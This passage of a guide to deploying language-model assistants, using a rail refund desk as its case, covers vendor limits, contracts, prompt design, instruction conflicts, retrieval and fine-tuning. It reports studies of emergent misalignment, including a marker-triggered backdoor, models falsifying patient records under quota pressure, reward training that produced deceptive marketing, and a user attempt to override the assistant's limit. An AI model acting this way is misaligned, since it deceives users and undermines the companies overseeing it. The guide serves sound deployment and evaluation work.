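The result is zero if nothing has changed, and the unit is the nat. Park assumes that the vendor's training sets a budget κ for each kind of decision, and that no prompt can move the model further than that, so d(p || p0) ≤ κ. (With more than two options, the same limit applies to the full set of probabilities.)

To reverse its recommendation, the model has to go from mostly B to mostly A, so p must fall below one half. The budget therefore has to be at least d(1/2 || p0), which equals 0.5 × ln(0.5 / p0) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / (1 − p0)).

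| Share of runs in which the model recommends B by default (p0) | First term | Second term | Minimum budget for a reversal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.90 | −0.294 | 0.805 | 0.51 nats |
| 0.99 | −0.342 | 1.956 | 1.61 nats |
| 0.999 | −0.346 | 3.107 | 2.76 nats |

Moving from 0.90 to 0.99 more than triples the minimum, because the second term grows as the alternative becomes rarer. The difference between 0.99 and 0.999 also matters a good deal, but a buyer who runs a case 50 times will probably see B every time or almost every time with either model.

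#### Park's experiments

The first experiment used 20 business decisions in areas such as physical safety, honesty and privacy. In one, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the problem (option A), or stop and find the source (option B). Park wrote each option B to match the values that vendors say they train for, and each option A to serve a legitimate business aim. Each model made every decision 50 times with neutral wording and 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and a threat from competitors.

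Park tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B. The base version has learned only to continue text, and Llama Instruct has had further training to follow instructions and behave well. A reversal counts only where the model favoured B (or was evenly split) under neutral wording.

| Model | Decisions where B was the default | Average share choosing B, all 20 decisions | Reversals under pressure |
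| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama base | 10 of 20 | 0.49 | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
| Llama Instruct | 19 of 20 | 0.89 | 5 of 57 (8.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 15 of 60 (25.0%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.00 | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

The results for Llama Instruct fit the formula. Pressure reversed two of the four decisions with a threshold below 0.3 nats, two of the six between 0.3 and 1.0, and none of the nine above 1.0. Reversals also varied by subject. Neither commercial model reversed on physical safety or honesty, but on the welfare of third parties GPT reversed in 78% of the tests and Claude in 11%.

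In the second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, 50 times each. The base version put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. For Llama Instruct, the figures were 28% and 42%. The extra training changed which group came first most often, but the rankings remained about as unequal, so the model was still not neutral. An organisation that never measured this wouldn't know whose interests its assistant favoured.

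Park also says that balanced rankings are "not nearby" for either model, but the paper's formula doesn't support this. The formula gives a minimum budget of about 0.05 nats for exactly equal weights, a tenth of what it takes to reverse a 90% default. Since this is only a minimum, it can't show that balance is out of reach.

#### What a closed model's rigidity can show

With Llama, Park could compare the same model before and after the vendor's extra training. Even there, the training taught the model to answer questions as well as to hold certain values. The base version chose B about half the time, which might mean it was open to persuasion or close to guessing.

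Park has no earlier version of GPT or Claude to compare, and accepts that the evidence about them is indirect. A closed model may stick to B because of its vendor's training, the text it learned from, or how Park worded the question. B may also be the better decision, since stopping production when contamination is rising is sound advice even in a financial crisis.

A buyer also cannot work out the budget from a model's defaults. GPT and Claude both chose B in every neutral run, so the formula gives the same minimum for both (0.664 nats, allowing for the small sample). But in the tests under pressure, GPT reversed 15 times and Claude only once.

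The biggest gap is that none of Park's three kinds of pressure involved telling the model to apply a company rule, which is what the rail company will do. Each described a situation and asked the model what to do. Park writes that better prompting cannot solve the problem, but the experiments didn't really test this. *Whose Alignment?* has some evidence against this claim. Spelling out the policy behind past decisions improved the models that had matched it poorly on fair-trial cases from the European Court of Human Rights, but gave inconsistent results on consumer credit decisions. A reasonable reading of the two studies is that clear instructions often work but not always, so a buyer has to test the rules it cares about.

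### Why a buyer might want the vendor's limits

Park's results show the problem with stubborn models, but a model that gives way under pressure is dangerous too. In the study by Li and colleagues, models that falsified patient records to meet a quota gave up a default they should have kept. Park says that flexibility trades off against safety, so a model that any legitimate argument can move will also be easier to move with a bad argument.

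The limits also protect people who had no part in the purchase. Suppose refund costs are over budget, and a manager at the rail company adds an instruction to tell passengers that the claims deadline has passed when it hasn't. A model that refuses to lie would protect the passengers and reduce the company's legal risk. Copying a company's past behaviour isn't always right either. *Whose Alignment?* notes that old credit decisions may contain patterns of discrimination, in which case a model that matched them more closely would be worse.

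But vendors choose their limits for a wide range of customers, and some won't suit a particular job. Park gives the hypothetical case of an organisation that the law requires to allocate scarce medical resources by clinical criteria, but whose model won't endorse this because of its training against discrimination. The refund desk could have a milder version of the same problem with questions about disability. The company needs to know about such limits before launch so that it can send the affected cases to a clerk, but it doesn't need the right to remove them.

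### Contract terms and why buyers don't get them

A trial shows how a product behaved in the week it was tested. After that, the company depends largely on what the vendor has agreed to tell it. Park calls for contractual rights over a model's trained values and for new tests after every update. Most of the other terms below also appear in ordinary software contracts.

| Term | What the company would learn | Why a vendor may resist |
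| --- | --- | --- |
| Notice of changes | That behaviour may be about to change, in time to repeat its tests | Some changes are urgent, and small ones are frequent |
| Fixed versions | Whether a new error comes from the model or from the company's own changes | Keeping old versions running costs money |
| Logs | Which version answered, and whether a vendor's filter blocked or altered the answer | Records may reveal the vendor's methods |
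| Audit rights | What lies behind the vendor's test results | Trade secrets; a firm that rents a model can't open it to inspection |
| Permitted uses | Whether the vendor supports decisions about money, and on what conditions | A broad promise invites claims |
| Liability | How much confidence the vendor has in its own figures | One fault can recur in thousands of conversations |

One reason buyers fail to get these terms is that they are small customers. If a vendor charges 10p a conversation, the rail company pays it £60,000 a year. A large laboratory is unlikely to rewrite its standard contract for that. The smaller firm may be keener to negotiate, but it can't promise a fixed version unless the laboratory has promised it one.

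Another reason is that buyers don't always know what to ask for. Both the agencies and the vendors in the FactSheet study acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret technical answers. Vendors also have no reason to help. A vendor that plans to retire a model in eight months may prefer not to discuss fixed versions, and economists describe similar strategic silence in other contracts. A company that has already announced its new assistant also has little bargaining power.

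*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) examines software that predicts which college students are likely to drop out. The researchers report that contracts for such systems generally prohibit colleges from inspecting or changing the model, so colleges can only adjust its outputs. Using 168,550 student records from one Canadian college, they tested six methods of making the outputs fairer under simulated versions of those restrictions. The methods moved errors from one group of students to another without consistently reducing the disparities, and small, marginalised groups remained poorly served. Two methods favoured groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' versions defined disadvantage by group size. These were predictive models at a single college, so the results may not carry over to language models. Still, the rail company should be wary of a plan to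 correct its assistant's answers after they are generated, since its exception cases are also a small group.

### Three terms for the refund assistant

The company probably can't get every term in the table, so it should concentrate on those that help it find errors in refunds. A lawyer would have to tighten the wording, but the substance could be as follows.

1. *Changes.* "The vendor will run the assistant on the model version named in this contract. It will give 60 days' written notice before it changes that version, its own instructions to the model, or any filter that can block or alter an answer. During those 60 days, the company may use and test both the old and the new arrangement. If a security fault requires a faster change, the vendor will describe the change to the company within 24 hours."

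2. *Records.* "For each conversation, the vendor will record the model version, the vendor instructions in force and any action by a filter. The company may export these records at any time and may show them to an auditor who has agreed to keep them confidential."

3. *Exception claims.* "Before launch and after each change, an independent tester will run 200 exception claims that the company has selected and the vendor has not seen. If the assistant wrongly refuses more than ten, the company may postpone the launch or return to the previous version. If the faulty version has already dealt with passengers, the vendor will pay for clerks to recheck its exception claims. The vendor's fee will not depend on how many conversations close without staff."

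The first term covers instructions and filters because changing either can alter refund decisions even if the model stays the same. If the company chooses the smaller firm, it should ask to see the laboratory's matching promise before signing.

The second covers what the company can't record for itself, since it already has the text of every conversation. Suppose refusals of disability claims double in a week. If the records show that a new filter activates whenever a passenger mentions a medical condition, the company can take the problem to the vendor instead of changing its refund rules.

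The third term is a guarantee of the kind economists call bonding. Rechecking a month's 1,000 exception claims would take a clerk about 50 hours, so a vendor with a sound product risks little by agreeing. A vendor that refuses may only be following its lawyers' advice, but the company should ask why. The vendor can fairly object that it shouldn't pay for errors caused by the company's badly written rules. The term therefore needs to define a wrong refusal, and it can use the clerk check: a refusal is wrong if two clerks, working only from the instructions and documents the assistant had, would both have paid the claim.

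## Writing the instructions

After the rail company signs the contract, someone there has to write the system prompt. Usually a developer on the project team quickly drafts a paragraph in ordinary English, tries it on a few claims and adds a sentence for each thing that goes wrong.

### How a prompt grows

The developer's first draft might only tell the model that it is the company's refund assistant and should apply the refund table. He tries 20 claims. One reply runs to half a page, so he adds a word limit. Another recommends a cheaper coach, so he bans talk of other companies' fares. A third offers £75, so he adds the cap. After a week, the prompt reads:

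> You are the refund assistant for a rail company. Be friendly. Ask for the booking reference, the date and proof of which train the passenger meant to catch. Check the delay against the service record and apply the refund table. Refuse claims made more than 28 days after the journey. You may issue credit of up to £50. Do not discuss other companies' fares. Keep replies under 100 words.

It now works on all 20 claims, and it still has at least five gaps.

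| In the prompt | What is missing | Why 20 trials didn't show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "up to £50" | The limit is per customer, so earlier credits count | Each conversation looks correct on its own |
| "proof of which train" | Nobody needs proof if the line was closed all day | It matters only after a major disruption |
| "more than 28 days" | A disability can excuse a late claim, and a clerk must see the claim before any refusal | It affects few passengers |
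| "under 100 words" | What to leave out when a refusal needs a longer explanation | Most refusals are simple |
| (nothing) | Passengers who ask for a person must get one | The model usually does this anyway |

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) describe how developers normally write brief instructions and revise them when they see a fault, because they expect a model to fill gaps with common sense, as a person would. They list three kinds of requirement that this method tends to miss. Some are conditional, such as mentioning visas for trips abroad. Models rarely break others, such as never suggesting a dangerous activity, but the results are serious when they do. For the third kind, violations are hard to recognise without checking, for instance, whether the sights in an itinerary are really close together.

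They also give a formula for how many outputs a developer has to read. Let p be the chance that one randomly chosen output reveals the missing requirement. It is the product of three probabilities: that the requirement applies, that the model breaks it, and that the reader notices. To find the gap with probability P, the developer needs to read

N = ln(1 − P) / ln(1 − p)

outputs. If a requirement applies to 20% of cases, the model breaks it half the time and the reader always notices, then p is 0.1, and a 95% chance of finding it takes 29 outputs. The refund exceptions together apply to 2% of conversations, so with the same other figures p is 0.01 and N is 299. A single exception, such as the rule about line closures, might apply to 0.2%. That takes about 3,000 outputs, or 150 hours of reading at three minutes each, and the developer would need to start again after every substantial change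 to the prompt.

Testing takes far fewer claims if they are chosen deliberately. If every test claim comes from a day when the line was closed, p rises to 0.5 and five claims are enough. But whoever chooses those claims has to know that the exception exists, and in the rail company only the clerks do.

### What models do with requirements nobody wrote down

A missing requirement does no harm if the model meets it anyway. Yang and colleagues measured how often this happens on three tasks: explaining computer code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. They collected possible requirements from published prompts, from brainstorming by a language model and from errors in models' outputs. Three people marked the ones they thought important, which left 20 for each task. Each prompt contained ten of its task's 20 requirements, in rotation, so that the researchers could test every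 requirement both stated and left out. Short programs or a language model checked the answers, and a human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of the model's judgments.

In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement in at least 98% of its answers. The rate was highest for format requirements (70.7%), probably because vendors train models to lay out text in generally useful ways. It was only 22.9% for conditional requirements, compared with 53.2% for requirements that apply to every answer.

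The rail company's most important requirements are conditional, and the study probably overstates how often models meet such requirements. The checking model was instructed to count a requirement as met when its condition didn't apply to an example. A rule about disability that applies to 2% of conversations would therefore score 98% even if the assistant broke it every time it applied. The rule would then appear among the requirements that the assistant meets without being told.

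Developers also tend to write down the wrong things. Without any instruction, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from published prompts. Only 14.3% of those requirements were conditional, compared with 40% of the full set. The refund prompt has the same fault. It includes "Be friendly" because that was easy to think of, but almost any current model would be friendly without being told.

A model that fills a gap in its instructions correctly may stop doing so after an update, even if the prompt stays the same. Yang and colleagues compared three successive versions each of GPT-4o and Llama 3. Most updates made little difference or improved the results, but performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the share for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to produce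 them than the May version.

This is why the last gap in the table matters. The assistant already hands passengers to a clerk when they ask, so nobody writes down a rule requiring it. Then the vendor trains the next version to resolve more problems itself, and the assistant starts offering to help one more time instead. The company never specified the handover, so it probably doesn't test for that either.

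### Why not write everything down

The obvious remedy is a longer prompt, but models follow each instruction less reliably as the number grows. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, models met them 98.7% of the time on average. When they put 19 into one prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and the smaller Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. For an answer that has to meet 19 requirements, the expected number of misses is

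- at the rate for requirements stated singly: 19 × (1 − 0.987) ≈ 0.25
- at GPT-4o's rate for 19 together: 19 × (1 − 0.850) = 2.85

So the typical answer goes from probably having no faults to having about three. Models missed some requirements because they conflicted with others. For example, asking for an explanation that beginners can follow made models less likely to describe how the code handles errors. Other misses had no obvious cause, such as when GPT-4o's compliance with a request for analogies and examples fell by 81.3%.

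Yang and colleagues' results suggest that leaving requirements out of a prompt is often worse than stating them all, although they call stating everything an "anti-pattern". On two further tasks, health advice and lesson planning, models met 83.6% of the stated requirements and 59.5% of the unstated ones, or about 72% overall with half the list in the prompt. With 19 of the 20 requirements in the prompt, models still met 78.5% of them. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not come from the same set of models, but it doesn't support leaving out a requirement just to keep the prompt short.

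#### Newer models

Most of the models Yang and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models can handle more instructions, but they still have limits.

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules and counted the essays that broke none of them. The rules covered, for example, length, the opening word, and words to use or avoid.

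| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 93.8% | 91.9% | 85.0% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 82.5% | 59.4% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 31.2% | 11.9% |
| 80 | 0% | 1.9% | 0% |

If failures were independent, Sonnet 5 would need to follow each rule about 98.6% of the time to get 75% of answers completely right at 20 rules. The same calculation gives 96.5% at 40 rules, so a small drop per rule produces a large drop in completely right answers. Eliav also tried four layouts, including bullet points and a table, but none was reliably best. Moving the rules from the system prompt to the user's message helped two models, hurt two and made no clear difference to Sonnet 5.

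The limit is much lower for harder rules. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models on constraints such as avoiding a particular letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints at once less than half the time when there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so rearranging the list or choosing constraints that go well together doesn't help much. Having the model correct its own answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two constraints.

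*Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026) found that models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. When given 20 instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Part of this fall was unavoidable, because the instructions were picked at random and some contradicted each other (no answer can have both fewer than 50 words and more than 150). When a model drops an instruction, the software raises no error and the answer reads normally, so an adopter may not notice.

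The three experiments may not predict how well an assistant follows instructions at a refund desk, because every rule in them applies to every answer. A refund prompt might contain 25 rules, of which perhaps four affect a given claim. The assistant then has fewer rules to follow at once, but it has to work out which ones apply. The closest evidence comes from tests on prompts written for real applications. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews one such test, AgentIF, whose instructions are long and often conditional. The best model tested fully satisfied fewer than 30% of them. The AgentIF models are older than those in the three experiments, and the instructions also covered tool use and formatting, so the figure suggests only that real prompts can be harder to follow than they look.

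### Instructions that conflict

The vendor, the rail company and passengers all give the assistant instructions, and these can conflict. The usual design ranks the vendor's limits first, the rail company's system prompt second and the passenger's message third. Documents and other material the assistant looks up rank below all three, and the assistant should treat them as information, not instructions.

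In the refund case, a passenger might write that a supervisor has already approved £150 and the assistant should ignore its limit. Under the ranking, the model should keep to the limit. The ranking is less helpful if the passenger writes, "Please don't ask about my disability." The exception rules require the assistant to ask which assistance she booked, so following the ranking means pressing her for an answer. The company would probably prefer the assistant to pass her to a clerk, but it has to include that in the instructions.

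McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested whether models follow the ranking in *IH-Benchmark*. All three work for HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems and so has an interest in finding weaknesses. They ran 32 model configurations through 2,323 conflicts, repeating each conflict five times. Some of the conflicts were set in retail, finance or health. When a user's request conflicted with the system prompt, models followed the system prompt 84.6% of the time on average. In a second set of tests, the conflicting instruction was hidden in material that a tool returned. Overall scores, which combine both sets, ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%.

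If 500 of the company's 50,000 monthly passengers push against a rule, a model that follows the rule at the average rate of 84.6% breaks it for 77 of them. Models were weakest at keeping to limits on which tools they could use, and the company's model issues credit with a tool. The tests allowed the user only one message, whereas a passenger with a grievance can keep trying. Stricter wording in the system prompt helped only some models.

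Smaller models may not have a dependable ranking. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on ordinary conflicts between the system prompt and the user over formatting, wording and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. Llama 3.1 8B usually followed the user, while larger Gemma 4 models favoured the system prompt more strongly than smaller ones did. A company should therefore repeat these tests before switching to a smaller model. It should also have people check some of the results, since *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that models used as graders often preferred the answer that obeyed the user and broke the system prompt.

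Ranking prompts by priority can't settle a conflict between two lines of the same prompt. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler on the social network X. xAI apologised and attributed the posts to an update to Grok's instructions that was live for about 16 hours. According to xAI, the update added instructions to reply like a human, reflect the tone of the post being answered and not be afraid of offending people. In some threads, Grok followed these at the expense of its other instructions and echoed the hateful posts around it. xAI had a reason to prefer an explanation that didn't blame the underlying model, but its account is plausible, because an instruction to match a post's tone looks harmless to someone picturing a friendly post.

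The refund prompt has a milder conflict. A passenger whose claim fails needs the reason, the rule and a way to appeal, which may not fit into 100 words. The assistant will probably leave out how to appeal, because the word limit is explicit and the prompt doesn't mention appeals. Adding one sentence would resolve the conflict: "If a refusal needs more than 100 words, give the full explanation." Anand and Chattaraj tested a more systematic fix, in which one model rewrote the whole list, grouped related instructions and noted which should take priority in a conflict. This raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11.0 points and Gemini's by 3.3, but made no reliable difference to Sonnet's.

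### Where each rule should go

The company can leave out of the prompt anything the model does well by default, and it can enforce some rules in ordinary software instead.

#### Stating only what the model gets wrong

Yang and colleagues tested two automatic ways of improving a prompt with 19 requirements. The first had a model propose new wordings and scored each by how many of the 19 requirements the answers met. This raised accuracy by 5.8%. The second kept the wording but searched for the best subset of requirements to state, using the scores of earlier combinations to choose the next one to try. It raised accuracy by 3.8% and made prompts more than 40% shorter. Two general-purpose prompt optimisers, which didn't check individual requirements, gave inconsistent results.

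The gain is modest and uneven. Both methods added about eight points or more on product descriptions but less than one on travel advice. Yang and colleagues ran the main comparison on Llama 3.3, which they chose because it follows instructions less well, so a stronger model may gain less.

The search removes requirements that the current model meets unprompted, but according to the results on model updates, those are the ones most likely to lapse when the vendor changes the model. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers keep the full list of requirements, check all of them after each change and then decide again which to state. The company could safely drop "Be friendly" from the refund desk's instructions. It should keep the rule about asking for a person even if the model doesn't currently need it, because one more sentence has little downside and a lapse would be on the company's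 list of unacceptable outcomes.

#### Moving a rule into code

Some rules don't need a language model's judgment. The software that issues credit can calculate the limit itself:

credit paid = the smaller of (refund due) and (£50 − credit already given).

A passenger who has had £30 and is now due £40 gets £20, whatever the conversation contains. *Route Before Response* (2026) describes a customer-service design that applies the same approach to other decisions. The model proposes an action, then the code checks a list of rules in order of priority and applies the first whose condition is met, for instance that the system hasn't verified the customer's identity. The model cannot override the result.

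Showing the model a rule is much weaker than this. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a case similar to the refund desk. After a service outage, company policy required the assistant to offer an extension first, and a 50% credit if the customer declined. The researchers compared three ways of giving the assistant access to the policy, with 30 trials of each. The assistant retrieved the policy in all 90 trials, but the logs recorded the required credit step in only 20, 14 and 20 of the 30 trials for the three methods.

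Singh, Bastos and Mulang' (2026), in *Position*, go further, arguing that companies should use language models mainly to extract facts from text and leave rules and calculations to other software. They prove that such a system errs no more often than the model misreads the facts. If the assistant gets the travel date wrong in 2% of claims, at most 2% of decisions are wrong. However, the proof assumes that the rules in the software are correct and that the facts it needs are on file, so it covers non-compliance but not misspecification. The proof also compares this design with a weak baseline, a model that has no access to the company's records.

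Code can make a misspecified rule worse. If the company programs the 28-day deadline without the disability exception, the software will refuse every late claim from a disabled passenger, whereas a model might have made some allowance or referred the claim to a clerk. *Route Before Response* describes a design in which the last rule allows any action that no earlier rule has stopped, including actions that nobody thought to prohibit. The rail company could make its last rule "pass to a clerk" instead, though this would take more staff time.

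Translating a written policy into code also introduces errors. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model wrote code for the parts of a customer-service policy that depend on arithmetic and dates, such as baggage allowances and hours since booking. In airline tasks held back for testing, the first version of the code wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct actions. One round of repairs based on logged cases reduced this to 1.4%.

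For the refund assistant, a sensible division might look like this.

| Rule | Where it goes | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £50 per customer | Code | Simple arithmetic on the company's own records |
| No proof needed after a line closure | Code, using the service record | The closure is a recorded fact |
| Clerk must see a disability claim before refusal | Prompt and code | The model has to recognise the claim; the code then blocks the refusal |
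| Full explanation of a refusal | Prompt | It needs judgment about the particular case |
| Friendly tone | Unstated, but on the list of checks | Current models do it by default |

*Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) proposes that a rule can begin in the prompt and move into code once enough counterexamples have made it precise. For example, "Be lenient after major disruption" would start as an instruction. After a few months of disputed claims, the company may know that "major disruption" means a line closed for more than four hours, and can write that threshold into code.

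#### What it costs to check each requirement

All of this depends on being able to tell whether the assistant has met a requirement. A short program can check every payment against the £50 cap. To check "give a full explanation", the company needs a person or a model grader, and somebody has to check the grader. Yang and colleagues had a reviewer examine up to 20 judgments for each requirement, half of them passes and half failures where there were enough of each. At three minutes a judgment, checking 20 judgments for each of 25 requirements would take a clerk 25 hours.

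The company's computing costs depend on how often it repeats the exercise. One run of the rewording method cost about $5, although the full study made more than 1.5 million calls to language models because it tested many prompts, models and requirements. The clerk's time will probably cost more, especially for the exceptions, because she first has to find examples the assistant got wrong.

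## Adding company data, tools and other agents

The refund prompt instructs the assistant to apply the refund table, so someone has to supply the table. The assistant also needs the service record, a way to issue credit and perhaps a second assistant to handle complaints. A document, a set of training examples or a payment permission also acts as an instruction to the system, and each adds requirements that nobody has written down. Yet project teams tend to see adding them as technical work that begins once the specification is finished.

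### Documents that become the rules

Most companies connect their documents to a model through retrieval, in which a system looks up relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model answers.

1. Software splits every document into passages of a few hundred words.
2. A separate model converts each passage into a long list of numbers, an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
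3. When a passenger asks a question, the same model converts the question into a list of numbers.
4. The software ranks the passages by how close their lists are to the question's. The usual measure is the cosine, cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|), which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.
5. The software copies the top few passages into the model's input, and the model writes an answer from them.

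None of these steps checks whether a passage is still in force. Suppose the rail company used to pay for delays of 60 minutes or more but lowered the threshold to 30 minutes in April. A passenger who arrived 40 minutes late asks, "How late does my train have to be to get money back?" The software retrieves the top three passages.

| Passage | Threshold | Similarity to the question | Retrieved? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
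| Old website page, "How late does my train need to be?" | 60 minutes | 0.88 | Yes |
| Station leaflet copied from the old page | 60 minutes | 0.87 | Yes |
| Staff guide copied from the leaflet | 60 minutes | 0.85 | Yes |
| Current conditions, "Compensation thresholds" | 30 minutes | 0.81 | No |

The assistant refuses the claim because it has followed the documents it was given, and the three copies appear to confirm each other. If 5% of monthly conversations concern delays of 30 to 60 minutes, the company could wrongly refuse 2,500 passengers a month. The head of customer service might reasonably believe that she changed the rule in April.

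Contradictory pages cause less predictable errors. If the software retrieves both thresholds, the model may choose one, combine them or ask the passenger, so two passengers with identical claims can get different answers. Splitting documents into passages can also separate a rule from its exception. If the refund policy gives the 28-day deadline at the end of one passage and the disability exception at the start of the next, the software may retrieve only the deadline when someone asks about late claims.

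An assistant can also retrieve the right passage and fail to follow it. In the service-outage test described in the section on instructions, the assistant retrieved the policy every time but often omitted the required credit.

An error in an answer based on retrieved passages can therefore have three causes. The company may have left a wrong page in the collection, the software may have missed the right page, or the model may have ignored a page it had. The company can distinguish these only if it saves the retrieved passages with each conversation. Without them, the clerk check doesn't work, because the clerks can't see which passages the assistant had.

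Most of the remedies are ordinary record-keeping. Each rule needs one authoritative page with an owner and an effective date, and the software should search only pages that are in force. When someone retires a page, they also have to delete its copies from the search index, since taking it off the website may not remove them. Testing the software on a short list of questions with known answers, including one for every recent policy change, would have caught the 60-minute threshold on the first day.

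#### Air Canada's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows the harm such a contradiction can cause. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same answer linked to a page that said the airline didn't give bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused his request.

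Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected the argument. It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part was accurate and another wasn't. It also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

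The ruling doesn't establish what caused the error, although people often cite the case as an example of a language model inventing a policy. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. Someone may have written the answer by hand, or an older policy may have remained in the system. The conversation took place in the month that OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have used a large language model. The legal result would probably have been the same in any of these cases, but a company in Air Canada's position needs to know the cause because each would require a different repair.

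### Fine-tuning teaches more than the examples were meant to show

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples or rewards. For each example question and reply, training adjusts the model to make that reply slightly more likely. After thousands of examples, the model's replies have the features that the examples share, including features that nobody chose.

Suppose the rail company fine-tunes its assistant on 5,000 of its clerks' best replies, after a privacy officer has sensibly removed every conversation that mentions a medical condition. The remaining examples include no late claim that a clerk accepted because of a disability, so they fit the rule "refuse every late claim" as well as the real rule, which allows that exception. The assistant may also learn to write "I've asked my manager to look at this", as the clerks often did, although it has no manager to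 ask.

Rewards can go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the company rewards replies by passenger rating, and passengers who receive money give an average of 4.5 out of 5 while those who receive none give an average of 2. Paying another 10% of passengers then raises the overall average by 0.25, whether or not their claims are valid.

#### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can have side effects well beyond the subject of the training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the reply contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model ordinary questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance,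 the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

A comparison model was trained on the same flawed code, but in its examples the user asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. It showed almost no misalignment elsewhere, so the code alone didn't produce the effect. One reasonable interpretation is that training on replies that secretly harm the user also makes other behaviour typical of a harmful assistant more probable. Nobody specified that behaviour, but the examples were consistent with it.

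In another version's training data, the code was flawed only when the request contained a particular marker. That model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the marker was present but seemed normal otherwise, so a tester who didn't know the marker would probably have missed the problem.

Later work reproduced the effect with other data and models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found the effect in models rewarded for incorrect answers, and also found that further training on a few hundred good examples largely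 restored normal behaviour.

A rail company's archive won't be almost entirely bad, like the training data these researchers deliberately chose, but it can contain a consistent bad habit. If clerks under pressure regularly told passengers that a deadline had passed when it hadn't, those replies would resemble the experimental data enough to be a concern. Reading a sample of the examples before training takes much less work than finding the habit afterwards. The company should also rerun its full list of checks after fine-tuning, including those unrelated to refunds.

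#### Training models to win sales, votes or attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) rewarded models for winning over an audience, as many companies would. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote competing versions of sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of people from different backgrounds, who chose between the versions. The researchers then trained the models on the versions that won.

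| Task | Gain in the target | Change in unwanted content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Elections | 4.9% more votes | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

The models had instructions to stay truthful, so these results reflect non-compliance as well as a badly chosen reward. The reward also changed the models through fine-tuning, whereas the performance targets discussed earlier influenced a model through its prompt. A company can delete a target from a prompt, but to undo fine-tuning it has to retrain the model or return to an earlier version.

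The figures are relative changes, so a large percentage can describe a small number of posts. The audience was made up of language-model personas, which can't return a disappointing product or stop trusting a seller. Another model judged which content was deceptive. Real customers might punish deception more, though probably after the sale. The direction of the results is still plausible, because a false claim that helps win the comparison gets into the training data and nothing in the reward removes it.

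The refund assistant probably doesn't need fine-tuning on old replies. Current models already write politely, and a rule about money is easier to inspect and change in a document or in code than in a fine-tuned model.

### Tools and what they permit

A language model only produces text. To let it act, developers connect it to tools, which are software with defined inputs. To pay a refund, the refund assistant writes a structured request containing, say, the name of the credit tool, a customer number and the amount, £40. Other software reads the request and moves the money.

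This is why the £50 cap belongs in code. A sentence in the prompt only makes a larger request less likely, while a check in the credit tool rejects it whatever the model has written. But the check works only if it is correct and the model has no other way to achieve the same result.

#### The deleted database at SaaStr

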